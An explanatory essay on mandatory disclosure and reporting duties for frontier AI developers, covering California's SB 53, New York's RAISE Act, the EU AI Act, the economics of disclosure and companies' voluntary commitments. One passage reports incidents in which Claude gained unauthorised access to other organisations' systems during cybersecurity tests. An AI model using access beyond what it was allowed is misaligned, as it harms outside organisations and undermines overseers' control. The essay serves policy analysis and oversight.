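# Mandatory disclosure and reporting requirements in AI governance

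## What disclosure and reporting duties are

Companies that develop AI models know far more about them than governments, customers or the public do. Disclosure and reporting requirements are laws that oblige those companies, and some of the organisations that use their models, to share part of what they know. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted such laws for the most capable models. In the United States, these requirements passed while stricter proposals failed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with their international counterparts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

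The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, lists some of what developers know and outsiders do not, such as what data a model was trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did in internal tests. Economists call such a gap an information asymmetry. Outside researchers cannot close it by training a comparable model themselves, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They can test the models that companies release, but the leading companies keep stronger ones in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people as saying that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills does not name these people, but some public evidence supports their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased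 version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal model that outsiders know only as "Model 2".

Without a legal duty, companies differ widely in how much they share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either makes public or does not. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which used new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, but part of it is because some companies disclosed less. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train its model) in 2024 but not in 2025.

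A developer's files may also contain evidence of incidents that the developer has not yet noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after a configuration mistake connected it to the open internet. The search missed a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found that case in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A duty to report known incidents would not by itself have revealed the January case sooner, because Anthropic had not noticed the evidence during the roughly seven months it was in the logs.

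*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator with the power to demand information must already know which companies to ask, and that it often does not know this when systems run only inside a company. Outside experts sometimes get access, but on terms the company sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic held the right to redact their text or veto its publication, though it redacted nothing.

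### Who receives the information

Disclosure means making information available to the public, to customers or to the people an AI system affects. Reporting means giving information to a government body, often in confidence. Either duty can fall on a developer or a deployer. A developer is a company that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer that screens job applicants with one.

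California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, contains a clear example of disclosure to the public. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. (The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.) Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. They may put all of this in the system card, the document on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers already publish with a model.

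The same section creates a reporting duty. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes these summaries as confidential. They cover models that the transparency report misses, because that report is due only when a model reaches third parties. For a model kept inside the company, like the ones in Mills's account, SB 53 therefore requires a risk summary for the state but no public report.

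The clearest examples for business customers are European. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign it must tell downstream deployers and users where to report serious incidents, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The Act itself also requires providers to give technical documentation to companies that build a model into their own products.

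People affected by an AI system may not have chosen to deal with it and may not know it is there. Utah requires chatbots in various settings to identify themselves as artificial (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Unlike a system card, such a notice can be one sentence long and needs no expertise to understand.

The choice of recipient matters because the same fact can be useful to one reader and harmful in the hands of another. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give the example of the share of a company's computing power that goes to models in internal use. Regulators could use that figure to judge how fast the company is handing its research over to AI, but competitors could use it to work out the company's strategy and might speed up in response. Charnock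 and colleagues propose giving the public a rough summary and giving regulators and trusted third parties the details in confidence. They concede that this cannot protect a company from a regulator who finds its practices alarming, though for regulators, finding such practices is much of the purpose of disclosure. They also note that neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal models a developer must hand over.

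Laws differ on whether the same document must be published or only reported to regulators. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks, on public websites. In the EU, companies submit theirs privately to regulators. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts this difference in California's favour.

### Licensing, standards and liability

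Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack. Under a licensing regime, the developer may not release the model until a government body approves it. Under a binding safety standard, the developer may release the model without approval if it meets a fixed requirement, such as refusing a set share of requests for such help. Liability law allows the release but makes the developer pay damages if an attack later happens and the victims can show that the model contributed to it. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish the test result, or a summary of it, but lets the developer decide whether to release the model.

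Alternatives to disclosure have had serious backers. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. California's SB 1047, the failed predecessor of SB 53, would have set a binding standard by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement. Liability needs no new statute, because ordinary tort law already applies to AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear how well liability works for AI, because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users, and victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

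One reason they struggle is that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Disclosure can therefore make both liability and the heavier instruments work better. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a precondition for restraint. Without it, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew that the model existed. Brookings defends SB 53 on the milder ground that it would gather evidence that later rules will need. The strength of this defence depends on how likely legislatures are to act on what they learn.

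A statute can also combine disclosure duties with binding standards. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Only the duty to publish concerns disclosure. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under section 22757.15 of the same code, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The framework is therefore a binding standard written by the company that must obey it. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

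New York's RAISE Act is closer to licensing because it comes close to creating a register of permitted developers. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the filing every two years. But the sanction is much weaker than a licensing authority's power to stop a release. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid assessments. Over a full year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the law covers.

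The EU requires providers of the most capable models to do four things: report incidents, evaluate their models, maintain cybersecurity, and assess and mitigate risk. Illinois has added independent audits of developers' compliance, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a US state AI law. All these places combine disclosure and reporting with some duty to act.

### From voluntary promises to state law

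The duties took shape within about three years:

- **July 2023:** Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make voluntary commitments at the White House, including public reports on what their models can and cannot do.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. President Donald Trump rescinds it in January 2025.
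- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish safety frameworks.
- **June 2024:** The EU enacts the AI Act, which enters into force on 1 August and applies in stages.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presents as a law that both protects the public and helps the industry grow. It takes effect in January 2026.
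- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027.
- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315, as reported in WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

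The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. SB 53 deals with this mismatch partly by having each large frontier developer define for itself the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the thresholds can change without a vote in the legislature.

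Companies revise such thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists changes to the company's safety policy since the report's previous edition, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But a company that writes a threshold is usually also the first to judge whether a model has crossed it, and outsiders may disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

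The parts of SB 53 that can currently change fastest are the ones developers control. The definitions in the statute change more slowly. Section 22757.14 of the California code requires the state's Department of Technology to review terms such as "frontier model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes. The case for disclosure and reporting duties depends on what makes them adaptable and on the drawbacks of that adaptability.

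## How disclosed information is meant to change conduct

A published test result makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. Supporters of disclosure expect four groups to act: buyers and investors, the disclosing company's own managers, outsiders who can shame or sue the company, and governments.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI models for its customer service. If both developers publish how often their models leak private data, the bank can pick the one that leaks less. The other developer loses a sale, works out why and fixes the problem. Investors can apply similar pressure by putting their money elsewhere. For this to work, the bank must read the figure, understand it, care about it and have another model to choose.

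A company may also change its conduct before outsiders read what it discloses. To publish a figure, it must first measure something, and the measurement may reveal a problem that managers did not know about. If they expect outsiders to see the figure, they have a reason to fix the problem first. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access in roughly this way, while gathering transcripts for METR.

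Journalists, courts and regulators can compare what a company published with what it did. If a company promises in its safety framework to run a certain test before release, a reporter can check whether it did, and California's Attorney General can enforce the promise under SB 53. Companies that expect this scrutiny have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or weaker ones.

Bommasani and colleagues write that governments can use disclosed information to vet the AI they buy, design better rules, and direct limited enforcement resources at the right targets. Government action is probably the slowest way for disclosure to change conduct, and a legislature may never respond.

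### Why companies might disclose without a law

Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that good companies will disclose voluntarily and that this will force nearly all the others to follow. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, trace it to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Four hypothetical developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know the four scores but not which developer has which. They value a developer at its true score if it discloses, and at the average score of all silent developers if it doesn't. Disclosure is free, and buyers can verify it.

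If all four developers stay silent, buyers value each of them at the average score of 60, so the developer at 90 gains by publishing. The other three average 50, so the developer at 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 40, so the developer at 50 also publishes. The developer at 30 has nothing to gain from publishing, but buyers can now work out its score anyway.

| Developers still silent | Value buyers place on silence | What the best of them gets by disclosing for free | What it gets if disclosure costs 15 |
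|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| 50, 30 | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

Now suppose that disclosure costs 15, perhaps for extra testing and legal review. The developers at 90 and 70 still publish. But the developer at 50 would end up with 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent, so the unravelling stops there. Buyers value the two silent developers at 40 each, although one is worth 50 and the other 30.

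The silence also weakens the incentive to improve. If the developer at 30 raises its score to 50 and says nothing, buyers still value it at 40. It would gain from publishing only if its score rose above 55. If the law made everyone publish, the same improvement would earn it 20. However, the two developers that would have stayed silent would each have to spend 15. In this example, a mandate is worth having only if it leads to better choices and safer models worth more than 30.

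Unravelling can also fail for reasons other than cost. If buyers cannot verify a score, the developer that scored 30 can claim 90, and a duty to publish will not help unless someone checks. If buyers do not notice that a developer has disclosed nothing, they will not penalize it. And if the danger falls on other people, buyers may not pay for safety. A firm that rents a model to write software loses little when the same model helps a stranger plan an attack. In that case, a mandate can still give the information to regulators and journalists, who have other reasons to care.

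Companies sometimes stay silent even when disclosure is inexpensive. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Ginger Zhe Jin, in a 2015 essay for The Regulatory Review, reports that restaurants posted grades for only 57.6% of inspections, and that 48% of the restaurants that withheld theirs had earned an A. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of this kind of voluntary grading, attributes the pattern partly to the better A restaurants feeling confident enough not to advertise their grade, while weaker As and better Bs post theirs to stand out. Voluntary disclosure by AI companies is also incomplete, judging by the low average score in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index.

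### What has to happen after publication

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe a cycle of steps needed for disclosure to change a company's conduct. People must receive the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and it must change what they decide. The company must then notice the change in their behaviour, connect it with the disclosure and respond by improving. The next disclosure records the improvement, and the cycle repeats. If any step is missing, the company has no reason to change in response to its customers.

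Fung, Graham and Weil use restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles as their model case. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had no posted grade to see.

Jin and Leslie combined every county inspection from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' tax records and with hospital admissions across California. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The effect on hygiene was almost as large in cities where posting was still voluntary, as expected under the unravelling argument. However,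 Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants there may have expected posting to become compulsory.

The fall in hospital admissions mattered because inspectors may mark more generously once a low grade costs a restaurant money, which would raise scores without improving hygiene. The fall also persuaded policymakers. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the debates it identified.

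Ho and colleagues found that the result did not hold up. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before the cards, so illness was already falling when they appeared. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still unusual compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern, and the hospital data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The data also do not show that grading failed, because, as Ho and colleagues noted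 in an earlier version of their paper, better research designs cannot detect even a substantial effect in them.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. There is therefore decent evidence that diners used the grades and that restaurants had money at stake, but it is less certain that the food became safer.

Where people see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a trial in which the review site Yelp showed San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A pop-up warning on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to receive a second. The city already collected the scores, so the trial changed only how and where customers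 saw them.

### When companies improve the score instead

Leslie warned against copying restaurant grades everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor. Something similar had already happened in heart surgery.

New York began publishing the death rates of each hospital's heart bypass patients in December 1990, and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases don't record. A surgeon can therefore improve a published death rate by turning away patients who look likely to die, as well as by operating better.

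*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere in the US from 1987 to 1994. It covered everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as those who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have little influence over who has a heart attack. After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than before, relative to other states, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole were no healthier.

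The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, with more of the severely ill going to teaching hospitals. Bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

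Earlier studies of New York had reported dramatic improvements, but they counted only patients who had the operation. Deaths in that group can fall simply because surgeons choose healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Similarly, an AI developer that must publish safety results can make the model safer, or it can pick tests the model will pass and train it to do well on them. New York's health department calculated the death rates itself, but under SB 53, developers run their own tests and set their own thresholds, which leaves them more room to improve their scores without making the model safer.

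Disclosure can also change how honest people are. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied what happens when advisers reveal a conflict of interest. In the experiment, as described in Cain's dissertation of the same title, some of the 147 students saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Others examined the jar closely and gave the guessers written advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

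When advisers, like guessers, earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested $16.48 on average. When advisers earned more for high guesses and the guessers did not know it, they suggested $20.16. When the guessers knew, advisers suggested $24.16. Guessers who knew marked the advice down by about $2.50 more than those who did not, which was too little to offset the extra $4. With disclosure, guessers' average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69. Their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, though this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

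Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate when they expect others to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that later experiments have had mixed results on how general the effect is. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms weaken it. Cain and Banker are unconvinced, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain and colleagues' own experiment is weak evidence about how AI developers behave, because it tested students guessing at coins for a few dollars rather than companies with lawyers. It does show that a warning can fail to protect people who read and believe it.

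### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that mandated disclosure usually fails. They summarise their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). Disclosure laws exist because ordinary people know less than the specialists they deal with. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that the same lack of expertise stops people from using complicated information once they have it, and that most do not want to read it anyway. Lawmakers have tried summaries, charts, scores and plainer wording for decades, with little progress.

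Even a well-designed disclosure form competes with other forms for the reader's attention. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned a mortgage disclosure form, which did well in experiments. But it is only one of at least 50 forms that a borrower receives when signing for a real mortgage, and together they can run to more than a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to a shared pasture that every lawmaker uses and nobody manages. Each new disclosure takes some attention away from the rest, and no single agency can reduce the total number.

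Some defenders reply that experts can read the documents and advise everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and do not need it. They also reject the idea that critics must propose something better, since dropping a rule that does not work loses nothing. Their original article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, goes further and argues that mandates often harm the people they are supposed to help. They argue that the laws keep passing because disclosure appeals to people of every ideology and companies prefer it to stricter regulation.

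Jin replied in The Regulatory Review that disclosure can work even when customers do nothing. After Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published ratings of kidney dialysis centres, death rates fell at poorly rated centres, although the ratings did not change how many patients each centre treated. When water suppliers had to tell customers about contaminants, large suppliers cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can rarely change their water supplier, so lost sales probably do not explain the cuts. Jin suggests that managers fear looking bad in public.

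Her third example is pollution. Under a 1986 law, US factories must report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Before the first reports came out, some large companies committed to cutting their pollution by as much as 90%. The timing supports the idea that companies change when they have to measure something and expect others to see it. But a commitment is weaker evidence than a measured cut, and the companies that promised the most may have been the ones that could cut most cheaply.

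Eric Orts, another contributor to the debate in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider picked the wrong examples. They feature the very long terms that Apple's iTunes customers had to accept, but private lawyers wrote much of that text to protect the company, and no government required it. Orts thinks financial reporting by listed companies works better because it probably reduces fraud and gives investors and officials grounds to sue when a company lies. Charles Howland, writing in the same 2015 series, *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?*, finds many of the criticisms weak when applied to the environment, health and safety, except for product warnings.

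Ben-Shahar and Schneider were not persuaded, and in *Response to Disclosurites* they urged their opponents to stop giving lawmakers false hope and to offer alternatives that deal with the underlying problems more directly. Another essay in The Regulatory Review agrees that most disclosure fails but blames lawmakers for using it as a "fig leaf" in place of proper regulation.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute, but governments seldom collect it. Fraas and Lutter (2016), in *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, found that US agencies rarely base disclosure requirements on valid, controlled studies of whether the requirements work.

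Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandated disclosure is strongest where a busy person with no training has to use the information, as with a mortgage or a medical consent form, and weaker where a manager, regulator or lawyer can act on it instead. But the water suppliers in Jin's example were cutting violations, so binding limits on contaminants already existed, and publicity helped to enforce them. Frontier AI has few such limits, apart from those that developers write for themselves.

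### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at Governor Newsom's request and published it in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. They looked to the history of other industries for guidance, but stressed that AI companies do not necessarily share those industries' motives.

Tobacco is their starkest case. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies publicly stressed doubt and paid for research that would keep the question open. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied against stronger wording. Lawsuits eventually exposed their internal documents, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory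 attorneys general. The payments over the first 25 years totaled an estimated $200–240 billion.

Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should have been able to assess the companies' research.

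Both cases show what companies can hide, but they are weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have changed much. Independent scientists had already published the link between smoking and cancer, and Exxon's projections agreed with academic ones, so politicians could have acted on the public research. The internal documents added proof that the companies *knew*, which is what mattered in court. The tobacco case is therefore better evidence that disclosure helps outsiders hold companies to account than that governments act once they are informed. The packet warning also shows that industry lobbying can strip a disclosure of most of its content.

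The history of the internet is even more discouraging about governments, because public information about security weaknesses did not lead to reform. Researchers were writing openly about computer security in the 1970s, and one 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time and left the weak designs in place. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-spreading program that reached 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained.

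Bommasani and colleagues balance these failures with three successes: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. The US government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and by official estimates they save more than 8,900 lives a year. But none of the three worked mainly through disclosure. Regulators evaluate pesticides for safety, building codes set the height of stairs, and carmakers had to install the belts. The three cases are therefore better evidence for binding standards than for disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues partly accept this point. They call transparency necessary but insufficient, and want independent experts to verify what companies publish.

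### Which routes are plausible for frontier AI

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so any judgement about how disclosure affects conduct in frontier AI rests mostly on evidence from other industries and on reasoning about how the market works.

Pressure from buyers looks weakest. The catastrophes that SB 53 covers would fall largely on people who never bought the model. Bommasani and colleagues note that a seat belt protects the person who wears it, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. A company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably compare price and ability and ignore what the developer discloses about biological weapons. Pressure from buyers matters more for faults that hurt them directly, such as leaked data.

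Developers are more likely to improve because they must measure risks and expect scrutiny. There are only a few of them, each with a reputation to protect, and a bad result can become news within hours. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety practices that outsiders have verified. Verification is essential because without it, developers can improve their published results by choosing easier cases, as the heart surgeons did.

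Accountability to outsiders has the firmest basis because it needs only a few competent readers. An evaluator at METR, a journalist or a lawyer in the Attorney General's office can study a long system card for everyone else. Evaluators cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, whereas a restaurant critic can simply order a meal, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that intermediaries can manage without mandates does not apply well to AI. The main weakness of this accountability is that it covers only what a company has promised, and under SB 53 the company writes most of those promises itself.

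Governments will certainly learn things from these laws they could not otherwise learn, such as how developers assess the risks of models they use only internally. They are much less certain to act on the information. SB 53 does not let the officials who read those assessments stop a company from using or releasing a model, so any change after an alarming report would still require a new law, a lawsuit or the company's cooperation.

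## Voluntary commitments to disclose, and whether companies kept them

Many frontier developers promised to publish safety information before any US state required it. Their record shows how much companies disclose when nobody can punish them for withholding information.

### What companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text. The sixth, which is the main commitment to disclose, is to publish a report on every significant new model the companies release to the public. The report should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous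 capabilities with each other and with governments, and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

The reporting promise originally covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without having to report on them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to each signatory's own best model. The promise then applied to trailing companies too, but still didn't cover new models weaker than their maker's best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

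According to the White House fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies undertook the commitments "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

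The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a wider membership. The 16 original signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

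The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments and whether outsiders helped to assess the risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In practice, each company decides for itself what is disproportionate. A company could change its approach if it published its reasons. Again, there was no penalty for a breach.

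The G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of talks on AI among seven rich democracies, produced a code of conduct with 11 commitments in 2023. Companies did not sign the code, unlike the White House text. Instead, in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched a questionnaire about how companies follow the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to answer it. The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025, but it cannot fine a company that refuses or answers vaguely.

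The questions are mostly about a company's general practices. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, asks what a company does to identify and evaluate risks. OpenAI replies that it assesses models before release, tests them adversarially and monitors their use. Readers learn what kinds of checks OpenAI runs, but not how a particular model did in them.

At a summit in India in February 2026, the country's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on behalf of leading developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam. IAPP's *Notes from Asia Pacific region* describes two promises. Companies will share anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills, and they will improve tests of how models perform in different languages and contexts. The commitments have little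 to do with the severe risks that dominated the Seoul text. But the first promise could fill a gap, because Wan and colleagues list usage data among the subjects on which companies are most secretive.

### Whether they kept their promises

In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough check of those commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator. They gave a point only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

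The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies did better at reporting their models' strengths than their weaknesses. All 16 published something about what their models could do, which also helps to market them. But OpenAI, despite its high overall score, got no credit for reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

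A low score does not always mean that a company broke a commitment. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some may have had good security but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves, and none had promised to publish them. Silence about a model's limitations is less excusable, because the sixth commitment was to publish them. Some scores were also too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images received full marks.

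The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare them with and no similar group of companies that had made no commitments.

As the deadline for the Seoul commitments passed in February 2025, The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to assess the 16 original signatories against each component of the commitments. A press release carried in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reports that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, failed on at least one component. The test is strict, because a company with a decent framework that lacks one element fails, as does one that published nothing.

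METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published policies when 20 had signed the commitments in Seoul, so at least eight signatories had missed the deadline or were about to miss it.

Some of the companies that did publish policies later weakened them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, though the grades cover safety in general, not only disclosure. Weakening a pledge does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they explain why.

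### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

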